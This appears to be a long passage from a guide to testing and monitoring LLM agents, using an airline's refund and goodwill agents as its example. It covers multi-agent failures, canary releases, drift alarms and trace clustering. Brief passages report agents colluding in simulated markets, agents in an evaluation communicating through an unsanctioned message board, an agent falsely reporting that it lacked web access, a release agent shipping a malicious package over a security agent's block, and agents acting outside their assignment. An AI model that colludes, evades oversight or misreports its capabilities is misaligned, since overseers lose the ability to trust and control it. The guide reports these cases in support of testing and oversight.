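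A changed fingerprint doesn't always mean harm. If the airline's new prompt makes the agent ask one more question before it books, the traces become longer and cost more to run, but customers may be better off. Some harmful changes also barely affect the fingerprint. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking 25 hours after purchase may use the same tools, in the same number of steps, as one that correctly cancels after 23 hours.

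It is also unclear how many of the detections were real. *AgentAssay* did not plant any known regressions in this comparison, and says such experiments are still in preparation. It also does not report how often the fingerprint test raises an alarm when it compares an unchanged agent with itself. Its text gives detection rates of 79% or 80% for fingerprints and 98% for the full system, but its table gives 86% and 94%.

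*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) shows how to check a test for false alarms and for missed effects. It compared each of seven agents with itself, using different random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices). When all the cases in a run shared one seed, the results varied 1.7 times as much as they would have if the cases were independent, so an ordinary test would have raised too many false alarms. Giving each case its own seed solved the problem. The study then added artificial effects of known size to one agent's results. A test with six runs per side found a three-point effect every time, while a standard test with one run per side found it in 29.5% of trials.

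The airline could do the same before relying on fingerprints. It would split 200 runs of the current agent into two random halves, compare them, and repeat this many times to measure how often the test raises a false alarm. It would then add a known fault to the prompt, such as a 48-hour cancellation limit, and measure how often the test detects it. Until then, fingerprints are best used to choose which traces a person should read. They are most helpful when nobody intended to change the agent's behaviour, for instance after a model provider's unannounced update.

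The full system achieves its 100% saving by analysing traces that the team has already recorded and paid for, so it makes no new runs. This is a good way to apply a new rule to old conversations, and the airline could use it to find out how often its current agent has promised refunds it couldn't give. But those traces can't show how a new version behaves, and *AgentAssay* states that detecting a regression in a new version requires new runs. When it tests a new version, the airline can save only the cost of running the old version again, which is half of the 430 runs in the earlier example, provided that the tools, the servers and the simulated customer haven't changed since it recorded the traces.

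## Testing several agents together

An agent that passes every test on its own can still cause problems when it works with other agents. Suppose the airline divides its customer service among three agents. A chat agent talks to customers, a refund agent pays back fees and fare differences, and a goodwill agent sends travel certificates after bad service. The refund agent may pay up to $300 per incident, and the goodwill agent may send certificates worth up to $200. The airline limits the total to $400 per incident.

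The airline cancels a family's flight, and the family has to pay $300 more for seats on the next one. The refund agent pays back the $300. The goodwill agent reads an angry message from the father and sends certificates worth $200. The family has received $500, which is $100 over the overall limit. Yet both agents have kept to their own limits and would pass any test of those limits, including tests at $299 and $301. Unlike the double certificate, these payments break a written rule, but no agent has the job of enforcing it.

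Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

### A limit that belongs to no agent

Telling both agents about the overall limit seems the obvious remedy. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested something similar with a team of three agents, in which one planned the work, one ran commands and one checked the results. All three used OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, and the team as a whole was allowed 20 commands. Each set-up had five runs:

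| Set-up | Runs over the limit | Commands used |
|---|---:|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that could see the running total | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Harness refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |
| Fixed quota for each role | 0 of 5 | No more than 20 |

The last two results are unsurprising, since the software refused any command after the 20th. The second result is more useful. When teams could see the total, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. Five runs of one task can't show how often other teams would do this, but they are a good reason not to rely only on showing agents the total.

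An earlier trial in the same study failed because the software counted entries in an internal log instead of commands. It made no difference to the results, and teams ran between 22 and 67 commands. The airline would repeat this mistake if it capped the value of certificates but not refunds.

The airline's payment system should therefore keep a total for each incident and refuse any payment that would take it above $400. It has to check the total and record the payment in a single step. Otherwise both agents could look up the total at the same moment, find $0, and pay $300 and $200. The airline could instead divide the limit, for example into $250 for refunds and $150 for certificates. This needs no shared total, but the refund agent then can't pay a $300 claim even if the customer doesn't want a certificate.

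### How faults pass between agents

Many failures in agent teams don't involve a number that a payment system could check. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had its own private documents. The airline's agents all work for one company, but they also see different records, so many of the same failures could occur.

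Context can be lost when one agent hands a case to another. In the example of the sick passenger who has already flown out, the chat agent learns about the first flight but tells the refund agent only that the customer is ill, has insurance and wants to cancel. The refund agent should transfer this customer to a human, but if the customer hadn't left home, it should cancel the trip. The summary would be the same in both cases, so the refund agent can't tell which action is right.

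A better model would not solve this. Heng proves that if *k* situations look identical and each needs a different action, no way of choosing can guarantee more than a 1 in *k* chance of being right. In one test, an agent had to work out the current version of a shared setting from a log of changes. It solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event, but between 12 and 17 when that event was hidden and three answers were equally possible. Longer reasoning, a second agent as verifier and a majority vote of five attempts did not help. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40, and so did giving the agent a tool to look up the event. The refund agent should therefore look up the reservation itself instead of relying on the summary.

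Instructions can also change as agents pass them on. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents drop, narrow or broaden conditions such as price ceilings and approval requirements when they delegated part of a task. Even rare losses add up over a long chain. If each of five handoffs preserves every important detail 98% of the time, and the losses are independent, all the details survive in only about 90% of cases (0.98⁵).

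An agent may also accept another agent's mistake as fact. The researchers found no recorded run in which an agent went back to the source to check another agent's factual claim, although some agents did repeat calculations. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, but it could have fetched pages by typing commands. False reports like this spread through a team, and the other agents stopped trying. At the airline, the chat agent might report a delayed flight as cancelled, and the refund agent might then cancel an economy booking against policy.

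In circular delegation, agents pass a task around without anyone doing it. The refund agent asks the goodwill agent whether a certificate will settle the claim. The goodwill agent asks the chat agent what the customer wants, and the chat agent asks the refund agent what it can offer. Some teams in the study kept questioning one another and never submitted a result. In other teams, the lead agent submitted its work before the other agents had replied. This happened more often in larger teams.

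Shared memory can end up wrong when two agents write to it at about the same time. Suppose a note in the customer's file records the compensation paid so far, and both agents read "$0". The refund agent pays $300 and writes "$300". Then the goodwill agent pays $200 and replaces the note with "$200". The family has received $500, but the next agent to read the note will conclude that it can pay another $200.

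Databases can prevent this by rejecting a write if the record has changed since the writer read it. With a language model, the check must cover everything the agent read that influenced its decision, which may include a price from five messages earlier. Heng tested this with τ²-bench's phone company by changing a figure after the agent read it but before it acted. Ordinary policy checks let the agent act on the old figure in all 10 runs, while a check on what the agent had read prevented this every time.

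Each agent may also rely on another to do a check. The refund agent assumes that the chat agent has confirmed the customer's identity, and the chat agent assumes that the refund agent will do so before paying. Adding a reviewer helps only if the other agents have to obey it. In one scenario from Shekkizhar and colleagues, a security agent tried to block a malicious software package, but the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent it reviews may also miss the same problems. Reid and colleagues call this shared weakness "monoculture collapse".

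### Counting the failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, provide the best-known count of such failures. They collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building teams of agents and sorted the failures into 14 types. Human experts agreed closely when they labelled the same traces, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. A language model, whose labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77, then labelled the whole collection. The 14 types fall into three categories:

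| Category | Share of failures | Example at the airline |
|---|---:|---|
| Design of the system | About 44% | The goodwill agent ignores an instruction to send only one certificate |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | The refund agent doesn't ask which of two bookings the chat agent means |
| Checking of the task | About 24% | A reviewing agent approves a refund to the wrong card |

Many failures in the largest category, such as ignoring instructions or repeating a finished step, can happen when an agent works alone, so the airline's tests of single agents should find many of them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the three categories to three places where a team needs checks: the instructions for each agent, the handoffs, and the criteria for accepting the finished work.

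The most frequent failures are not necessarily the ones that decide whether a run succeeds. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same 14 types to agents that carry out investigations. Failed and successful runs differed most in incorrect verification, where an agent approves a wrong result. This occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap is unavoidable because successful runs contain fewer wrong results to approve. Still, it suggests that the airline should pay particular attention to its reviewing agents.

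Cemri and colleagues used models that are now old, so the shares may have changed. Two redesigns in their study raised success rates by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, which suggests that how a team is arranged matters as well as the model. The newer runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues show that agents on 2026 models still accept one another's claims without checking. They can't show whether this has become rarer, because the study was designed to identify which failures occur, not how often.

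### How groups of agents behave

One reason to use several agents is that they might correct one another's mistakes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works. Groups of agents answered questions on subjects such as finance, medicine and ethics, or wrote programs. After the first round, they saw one another's answers and could change their own. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

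In 94.9% of these failures, the group failed to recover from a mistake, and in 83.4% it went wrong in how it reached agreement. The researchers also labelled 500 successful discussions and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors occurred in about 35% of both successes and failures. But failed groups were much more likely to agree too early (71% against 20%) or to stick to a wrong interpretation of the question (60% against 8%).

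Whether discussion helped depended on the subject. Overall, 21% of discussions moved from a wrong majority to the right answer, and 4% moved from a right majority to a wrong answer. For medical questions, the figures were 56% and less than 1%. For ethical questions, they were 3% and 12%, so discussion did more harm than good. In 29% of the ethical discussions, a minority of agents had the right answer at first but failed to change the outcome.

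Deciding whether a stranded family deserves an exception is more like an ethical question than a medical one, so the airline shouldn't assume three agents will decide such cases better than one. Adding more agents may not help either, since groups of seven did not fail significantly less often than groups of three. Giving the agents documents to search helped much more, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 75% to 36%. These results come mostly from open-weight models weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and the agents only debated. Agents that share files and make payments may behave differently.

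Agents can also cooperate in ways that their owners don't want. Shekkizhar and colleagues had models play buyers in simulated markets. When the prompt encouraged collusion, some models colluded in almost every market, while others consistently refused. Without that encouragement, none colluded. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI security evaluation had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

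A good joint result can hide bad behaviour by one agent. In another scenario, a supplier's agent and a customer's agent negotiated compensation for a service failure. They filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure. The researchers therefore recommend judging each agent separately against the instructions of the person or company it works for. Similarly, the airline's chat agent could agree to the right refund after telling the customer about another passenger's claim.

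### A procedure for testing the team

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes how to test a team of agents by recording its steps, disrupting its work and checking the combined trace against rules. The paper, published in March, includes no experiments, so it is unclear how many faults the framework would find or how many false alarms it would raise. Most of its parts are still sensible, and the airline could build its tests around them.

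Tests of several agents together should start with pairs that hand work to each other, because a fault is much easier to trace between two agents than among five. Five agents form ten pairs, but only four pairs need testing if the other agents all communicate through the chat agent. For each handoff, the tester lists the information the receiving agent needs and checks whether it arrives. In the sick passenger's case, that includes the first flight, the reason for cancelling and anything the chat agent has already promised.

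Testing agents in pairs won't catch every error. Suppose the chat agent links a customer named John Smith to an e-mail address. The refund agent links that address to a payment account, and the goodwill agent links the account to a membership number that belongs to a different John Smith. Each link looks reasonable, and only someone who follows all three will notice that the agents have treated two people as one.

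Heng found such faults when separate agents matched terms across datasets, with each agent seeing only one pair of datasets. The combined results contained conflicts in 9 of 40 tasks. Checks on individual pairs found none of them, while a check on the whole network found all nine. Pairwise checks of shared records are enough if the connections between agents form a tree, for example when every agent reconciles its records with one central file, but may not be enough if the connections form a loop. In either case, a shared total such as the $400 limit needs its own check.

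The next stage is to run the whole team on complete incidents, from the cancelled flight to the last payment. Some of these runs should include a deliberate fault in one message. Faulty tools can mislead a single agent, and a faulty message can mislead a team in much the same way:

| Change to one message | Example | Behaviour to require |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt it | "Refund up to $150" becomes "Refund $150" | The refund agent checks what the customer actually paid |
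| Delay it | The refund agent's confirmation arrives ten minutes late | The chat agent checks whether the refund has gone through before asking again |
| Drop it | The note about the first flight never arrives | The refund agent looks up the reservation before cancelling |
| Repeat it | A request for a certificate arrives twice | The goodwill agent sends one certificate |

Changing only one message makes the results easier to interpret. The airline should also run each scenario several times without the change, because the team may sometimes fail anyway. Paduraru and colleagues require the team to detect a fault within a set number of steps, respond within a further set number, and still finish without breaking any rule.

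They also suggest searching for the smallest change that makes the team fail, measured partly by how much text it alters. This is a good way to set priorities. Agents often leave out a couple of words when they summarise, so the airline should worry more if losing the words "up to" is enough to cause an overpayment than if it takes a page of nonsense.

The tester then checks rules against the combined trace. Ordering rules work for a team as well as for a single agent, provided that every step carries the number of the incident it belongs to. The overall limit becomes:

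*For every incident k: refunds(k) + certificates(k) ≤ $400*

A program should check this after every payment, so that it identifies the step at which the total went over the limit.

Circular delegation needs a different kind of rule, because each message may be perfectly acceptable. Paduraru and colleagues measure the work that remains:

*Φ = unresolved subtasks + pending approvals + active retries*

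The program reports a lack of progress if Φ doesn't fall at any step within a chosen number of steps and the run hasn't ended. Suppose the family's case has two unresolved subtasks, the refund and the certificate, and one pending approval, so Φ = 3. If the agents exchange eight messages about who should go first, Φ stays at 3, and with a limit of six steps the program would report the lack of progress.

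This rule misses the case where the agents keep opening a new subtask and closing it again. Φ then alternates between 3 and 4, and because it falls at every second step, the program never reports a problem, although the team is getting nowhere. The airline could instead require Φ to reach a new low within the chosen number of steps, and restart the check whenever the customer makes a new request. It can set the number by looking at how long successful runs go without progress.

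### Finding the first faulty step

When an agent breaks a rule, the original mistake often happened at an earlier step. In the family's case, the total goes over $400 when the goodwill agent sends its certificates, but the chat agent may have made the original mistake by asking both agents to compensate the family for the same loss.

*AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) presents a program that searches for the original mistake. It links each step to the earlier steps that supplied its information, follows these links backwards from the error, and ranks the steps it finds as possible causes. The top-ranked step was correct in 94.9% of 550 test cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 reading the whole trace.

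The test was easier than diagnosing real failures. The cases were artificial, with 8 to 15 steps and one planted fault each, and 60% of the faults were in the second or third step. The program could find 87.3% of the faults using only each step's position. It did worst on cases with several plausible causes, which accounted for 12 of its 28 wrong answers. Real failures often have more than one cause, so the program is better suited to suggesting where a person should look first.

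The tester can then check the suggestion by replaying the run. Wang defines the root cause as the earliest decision whose correction would have prevented the error, so the airline can restore everything up to the suspect message, correct the message, and let the team continue from there, several times. If the team overpays in 9 of 10 replays with the original message and in 1 of 10 with the corrected one, the message is very probably a cause.

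Paduraru and colleagues recommend saving the random seed, the tool results and any faults the tester introduced, so that a run can be replayed. The airline should save the agents' messages too, because a model may answer differently even with the same seed.

The first faulty step isn't always the best one to fix. Rewriting the chat agent's prompt might prevent this overpayment, but a limit in the payment system would also stop overpayments that start in other ways.

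### Would fewer agents be better?

The airline could avoid some of this testing by using fewer agents. A single agent that handled both refunds and certificates would have a record of both payments in the same conversation. There is some evidence for this approach. In Heng's first experiment, a single agent with a matched budget never went over 20 commands in five runs. When one agent saw all the data in the matching tasks, it left no hidden conflicts.

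Reviews of other research reach similar conclusions. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that coordination overhead often cancels out the benefits of working together. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, cite several studies in which simpler systems generally did better than teams at the same cost. They also cite evidence that the arrangement of agents matters, with closed-loop designs, which feed results back for correction, neutralising more than 40% of the faults that caused one-way chains to collapse.

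Comparisons between teams and single agents can be misleading, because one side often has more information or more computing time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to control for this by giving five arrangements of agents the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and information. The arrangements forecast the answers to 100 prediction-market questions. No difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, although 100 questions may be too few to detect a modest difference.

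Heng also reanalysed published runs by six models. Full teams passed 36.0% of tasks, while single agents with all of a team's information passed 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). If a team is no better than one well-informed agent, the airline has little reason to pay for the extra messages and tests.

The airline may still have good reasons to keep some agents separate. The chat agent reads messages from strangers, who may try to manipulate it, so the airline may not want it to control payments. A travel agency's agent will represent the agency's customers, and the airline can't merge it with its own. Separate roles can also be useful when each agent has information the others lack. In the same published runs, removing the planner or the verifier from such a team lowered its pass rate by 11 to 14 percentage points.

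As with the 24-hour rule, a central check on the $400 limit is better than more testing. But the airline first has to realise that the limit needs enforcing, and it might discover this only by testing the refund and goodwill agents together. The payment system also can't detect that the chat agent left out the first flight, or that the refund agent accepted a false report about a cancellation.

The airline can't replace a central check with a manager agent either. A manager that works from the other agents' summaries can't see what those summaries leave out, and Heng's teams went over their limit even with both a planner and a verifier. The airline should merge the refund and goodwill agents unless it has a strong reason not to, and put the overall limit in the payment system. Its testers can then concentrate on the remaining handoffs, especially those with other companies' agents, whose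 prompts and records they can't inspect.

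## Releasing a change and checking live behaviour

Once the airline has scenarios, graders and a way to compare two versions, it has to decide when to run its tests. Running all of them after every edit would be safest, but too expensive. Suppose the airline handles 10,000 conversations a day and each test run costs $0.50, including the simulated customer and the grader. Comparing the old and new versions on five groups of scenarios takes about 3,300 runs, or $1,650. A team that makes ten edits a day would spend $16,500 daily.

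### A test schedule

The airline could instead match the size of each test to the occasion:

| When | What the airline runs | Cost | What stops the release |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Every edit | Code tests of the tools, and 60 runs at the edges of the policy | $30 | A failed code test, a breach of a serious rule, or three failed runs |
| Every night | 300 scenarios, once each, on the current live version | $150 | A significant fall from the average of the past two weeks |
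| Before a release | The full comparison of old and new versions | $1,650 | A significant fall in any group, or a breach of a serious rule |
| After a model or tool change | The full comparison, plus 400 runs with faulty tools and with all the agents together | $1,850 | The same, or a stand-in that no longer matches the real tool |
| Continuously | Code rules on all 10,000 conversations a day, and a model grader on 200 of them | $10 a day, plus staff time | A breach of a serious rule, or a drift alarm |

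The limit in the first row is three failures because an agent that passes 99% of these runs will fail three or more out of 60 only about 2% of the time, while one that has dropped to 90% will do so about 95% of the time. With ten edits a day, the team should expect roughly one false stop a week. A serious breach stops the release until somebody has read the trace.

The nightly run checks for changes that nobody at the airline made, such as a silent update to the model or a new price format from a supplier. Because the scenarios and the agent's prompt stay the same, a fall in the score suggests a change in the model, the tools or the test environment.

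Amazon Web Services' *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* recommends letting low-risk changes through automatic checks and sending high-risk ones to subject experts and the business owner. It warns that a single process for all changes either delays small ones or lets the agent gain new powers without proper scrutiny. At the airline, a corrected spelling in the greeting could go through automatically, but a higher refund limit should need a person's approval, even if every test passes.

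### Choosing a cheaper subset

The 60 runs after each edit can cover only part of the suite, so the team has to choose which part. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traces from earlier runs can help, using 31,779 traces from 58 full runs of coding agents. In 45 of the runs nothing changed, in six the same agent used different models or settings, and the other seven covered five different agents.

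The method first groups the tasks by how often the agent passed them in earlier runs. It removes words such as "passed" from the traces so the text doesn't reveal the result. An embedding model then turns each trace into a list of numbers, so that similar traces get similar numbers. The method picks the tasks in each group whose traces are closest to the group's average, taking more tasks from larger groups.

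A 10% subset cut the cost by about 90%. Across the six runs with different models, it would have used about 345 million tokens instead of 3.44 billion. The next table shows how far the pass rate on a 10% subset was from the pass rate on the full set in those runs, in percentage points:

| How the subset was chosen | Typical error | Largest error, typical subset | Largest error, unlucky subset (1 in 20) |
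|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 7.3 | 13.8 | 22.4 |
| At random within the groups | 5.0 | 9.6 | 15.9 |
| Closest to each group's average | 4.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

The last row has the same figure twice because the method always picks the same tasks when given the same history. Most of the reduction in typical error comes from grouping tasks by past results, which any team can do with a spreadsheet. The traces add a little accuracy and protect against unlucky draws. In one such draw of 12 tasks, the agent passed all 12, although its pass rate on the full set was 43%. The trace method's subset gave 42%.

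An error of four points is still large for a release decision. The full sets in this comparison had 250 tasks, so a 10% subset had 25, and each task was worth four points. The study also measured how well a subset estimates one version's pass rate, not how well it detects a difference between two versions. Some of the error may cancel out when both versions face the same tasks, but the study doesn't show how much.

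Ayyad and colleagues suggest running the full suite every week and the subset for each proposed change in between. They recommend using at least three past runs to choose the subset, and choosing again when the agent's behaviour changes substantially. All their tasks were code repairs, so the savings may differ in customer service.

The airline should choose only some of the 60 runs this way, because the method tends to select typical tasks, and a customer who booked 24 hours and ten minutes ago is not typical. The team should always include the serious boundary cases and use a subset chosen this way only to estimate how well the agent handles ordinary requests, such as baggage questions and simple bookings.

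### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new version receives a real customer's messages, but the customer sees only the old version's replies. The new version can look up bookings and flights, but when it tries to change something, the harness records the action without carrying it out.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel an uninsured economy booking that she made 25 hours ago. The live agent refuses, while the new version proposes to cancel. A person who reads both responses sees that the new version broke the 24-hour rule, and the customer is not harmed. In other cases, the old version may be wrong, or both responses may be acceptable.

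AWS recommends shadow runs as a fourth layer of testing, after tests of single components, combined components and whole tasks. Shadow runs expose the new version to requests that no tester thought of, in the same proportions as customers make them. The tools require care because one that looks like a lookup may change the live system, as when a flight search briefly reserves seats.

Shadow runs cannot show how customers would respond to the new version. If the old version asks a customer why she wants to cancel, but the new version would have offered her a different flight, her next message answers a question the new version never asked. The airline can instead give the new version the real conversation so far before each turn and compare one response at a time. But this hides errors that would build up over a conversation, because each turn follows the old version's earlier replies instead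 of the new version's own.

A shadow run also omits the steps that would follow a proposed action. If the harness doesn't issue the refund, the run can't show how the new version would have handled a failed payment. It also can't show whether customers would find the new replies confusing, or whether two agents would have paid the same claim. Some customers have to use the new version to find these things out.

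### Canary release and rollback

A canary release limits how many customers that is. Suppose the airline gives the new version 5% of its traffic, or 500 conversations a day. The old version fails in 2% of conversations, and the airline wants to know if the new one fails in 4%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the rise, the sample-size formula for comparing two versions gives:

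*n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,240*

The airline needs 1,240 conversations with each version, which takes the canary about two and a half days. If the new version does fail 4% of the time, about 50 of its 1,240 customers will experience a failure, instead of about 25. A full release would cause the same 25 extra failures in about three hours.

These figures assume that the airline identifies failures correctly. A grader that catches 90% of bad runs and passes 95% of good ones would flag 6.7% and 8.4% of conversations, and the airline would then need about 4,100 conversations per version, or more than eight days. Having people read the flagged traces would be better. The airline can also save time by grading many more of the old version's conversations. If it knows the old version's failure rate almost exactly, the canary needs only about 580 conversations,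 or little more than a day.

A quick result may still be misleading if the canary runs only from Monday to Wednesday and most families travel at weekends. The airline should compare the two versions over the same hours and, for important changes, wait a full week. It should assign each customer to a version at random and keep them on it when they return. Anthropic's guide to evals notes that comparisons with real users can take days or weeks and reveal little about why results differ unless someone reads the conversations.

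A canary can still miss rare failures. With 1,240 conversations, it has a 29% chance of missing a fault that affects one in a thousand. The airline could therefore raise the share in stages, for example from 5% to 25% and then to 100%, checking for serious breaches at each stage.

If the canary does badly, the airline has to roll back, returning everyone to the old version. AWS advises starting the rollback automatically when any of the measurements used to detect problems crosses its limit. It also advises rehearsing rollbacks, because teams that have never tried one may discover missing permissions or an old prompt that doesn't work with the new tools. The airline should store the prompt, tools, harness settings and model version as one release. It also needs to check that its provider still offers the old model.

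A rollback restores the previous version of the agent, but it doesn't reinstate a flight the faulty version wrongly cancelled. It also leaves the faulty version's notes in the agent's memory, where they could mislead the restored version. The airline should label every booking change, payment and memory note with the version that made it, so that staff can find the affected customers and remove the bad notes.

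### Checking live conversations

After the release, the airline can run code on every trace to find bookings changed before an identity check, payments above $400 per incident and cancellations outside the policy. These checks cost almost nothing to run, but they cover only rules that somebody has written down.

A model grader can look for less clear-cut faults, such as a wrong explanation of a refusal, in a random sample of 200 conversations a day. People then read the ones it flags. With the error rates above, the grader would flag about 13 conversations on a normal day, and fewer than four of those would be real failures. The airline may also want to grade suspicious conversations, such as unusually long ones, but it should count these separately. Otherwise, the measured failure rate would depend on how many suspicious conversations staff picked.

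The daily number of failures varies by chance, so a slow decline is easy to miss. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarm, a method that factories have used since the 1950s, adds up small increases over several days:

*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)*

Here *xₜ* is the number of failures on day *t*, and *k* is an allowance that the airline subtracts each day. The total *S* starts at zero and cannot fall below it. The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a limit, *h*.

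Suppose the airline confirms about four failures a day in its sample of 200, or 2%, and wants to notice a rise to eight. It sets *k* halfway between them, at 6, and also sets *h* at 6. Over eight days, the total might develop like this:

| Day | Failures | Calculation | Total |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 + 7 − 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 + 3 − 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 6 | 0 |
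| 5 | 8 | 0 + 8 − 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 + 7 − 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 + 6 − 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 3 + 9 − 6 | 6: alarm |

An alarm that required ten failures in a single day would not have sounded. With these settings, the CUSUM alarm sounds falsely roughly once a year. On average, it detects a rise to 4% in about three and a half days and a rise to 3% in about 12 days. A lower limit would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

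The alarm doesn't identify the cause. During a storm, the failure rate may rise because more customers have difficult problems, even if the agent hasn't changed. If the nightly suite's score has fallen too, the airline should first suspect the model or the tools. If the score is steady, the customers or the live data have probably changed, and the suite may need new scenarios.

### Searching for unfamiliar behaviour

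Rules and graders look for faults that somebody has already described. Finding other faults means searching the traces for patterns that nobody has specified in advance. A person can read a few dozen traces a day, and having a language model read all 10,000 may cost too much. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a cheaper method that the security company Rival uses on its own agents.

Taxi splits each trace into steps, such as a message or a tool call, and uses an embedding model to turn each step into numbers. A standard program then groups similar steps into clusters, and a language model reads a few examples from each cluster and names it. At the airline, the clusters might include "asks for the reservation number" and "searches for connecting flights". Staff can see how each cluster's share of the steps changes from day to day, and can search the full text of the traces.

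Dar describes five faults that users found with Taxi. In one case, a tool reported "no matches" for searches that should have succeeded. The agents often finished their tasks anyway by trying other methods, so the fault didn't show in the results. Users noticed it only when they saw thousands of steps side by side and many failed searches looked alike. In the other four cases, agents investigated things outside their assignment, looked up the same unchanging fact in every run, kept trying to use a program that wasn't installed, or failed because an access token had expired.

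These are anecdotes from the company that built the system. They show that clustering can find real faults, but not how many faults it misses or how much time staff waste on harmless clusters. Unusual behaviour is often harmless. Dar also used Taxi to analyse 10,515 runs in which four models judged possible security flaws in software, and most of the runs least typical of each model ended in a correct verdict.

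Taxi also has a weakness here, because its simplest method assigns every new step to the nearest existing cluster, even if the step is unlike anything in it. Suppose the airline's agent starts upgrading tickets so that it can cancel them. Taxi might file these steps under "changes cabin", where they would look like ordinary upgrades. Dar acknowledges that old clusters can misrepresent new data. The airline could rebuild the clusters every week and have someone read the steps that fit their clusters worst.

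Taxi can also produce scheduled reports. An agent examines the new traces since the last report and lists its findings, starting with those that would most surprise a competent reviewer. Every number in the report must come from a database query the agent ran during that investigation. The report would suit the airline as a weekly reading list, though a person still has to decide whether a surprising finding matters. Taxi still needs extra work to handle teams of agents, so the airline would have to link the traces of its chat, refund and goodwill agents itself.

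### Privacy, alarm fatigue and harm before detection

Live traces contain names, travel plans and card details. They can also contain health information, such as when a customer cancels because of illness, and European data protection law treats this as especially sensitive. The airline should remove personal details before it sends traces to a grader or a clustering program. But it can't simply delete names, because checking who owns a booking requires knowing whether two names belong to the same person. Replacing each customer's name with a consistent code solves most of this problem.

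Shadow runs need similar care because they may send a customer's messages to a second model provider that the airline has no suitable contract with. The airline should also set a date for deleting traces and restrict who can read them. If it wants to keep a failure as a test after that date, it can rebuild the case with an invented customer.

Too many alarms can be as bad as too few. If the airline has 30 code rules and each wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand, staff will get 300 false alarms a day. They will soon stop reading the alarms carefully and may miss one that reports a refund to a stranger. Twenty separate CUSUM alarms that each give one false alarm a year would together give one about every 18 days, which is much more manageable.

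The airline should therefore reserve immediate alarms for serious harm, such as a payment to the wrong person, and collect minor faults in a daily or weekly list. Each alarm needs someone responsible for responding to it. If a rule produces 50 alarms in a month and none leads to action, the team should correct or remove the rule.

Even a good alarm sounds only after a fault has affected some customers, which Anthropic's guide lists as a drawback of monitoring in general. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 4% across all 10,000 daily conversations, about 700 extra customers will have had a failure by the time the CUSUM alarm sounds. The canary in the earlier example would have revealed the same fault after about 25 extra failures, but a canary can't help when a supplier makes a change that affects everyone at once.

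The airline needs to limit in advance any harm that it can't easily undo. The payment system could pause all certificates if their total value in one hour reaches three times the usual amount. The cancellation tool could hold the customer's seat for 30 minutes before releasing it, so that staff or the customer can reverse a mistake. These delays would annoy some customers, so the airline should use them only where a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse.

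### Turning a live failure into a test

When a live check finds a failure, sending the agent the same customer message again often does not reproduce it. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what they call agent-reactive bugs, which occur only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly.

The researchers started with 32,373 reports from four open-source projects: the programming agents Codex and Gemini-CLI, and LangChain and CrewAI, which developers use to build agents. They read 3,037 of the reports by hand and found 255 agent-reactive bugs:

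| What the user saw | Bugs |
|---|---:|
| A wrong result with no warning | 108 |
| A crash | 71 |
| An error message in place of a reply | 34 |
| The same action repeated without progress | 33 |
| No response at all | 9 |

In one case, Gemini-CLI's model wrote a description of a code change that contained backticks. The text was valid, but the program that received it treated the words between the backticks as a command and dropped them from the description. Repeating the request would reveal this fault only if the model used backticks again.

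Chen and colleagues therefore recommend saving the model response that triggered the fault and using it in the test. They did not try this on the 255 bugs, but the reasoning is sound because a test with a saved response gives the same result every time.

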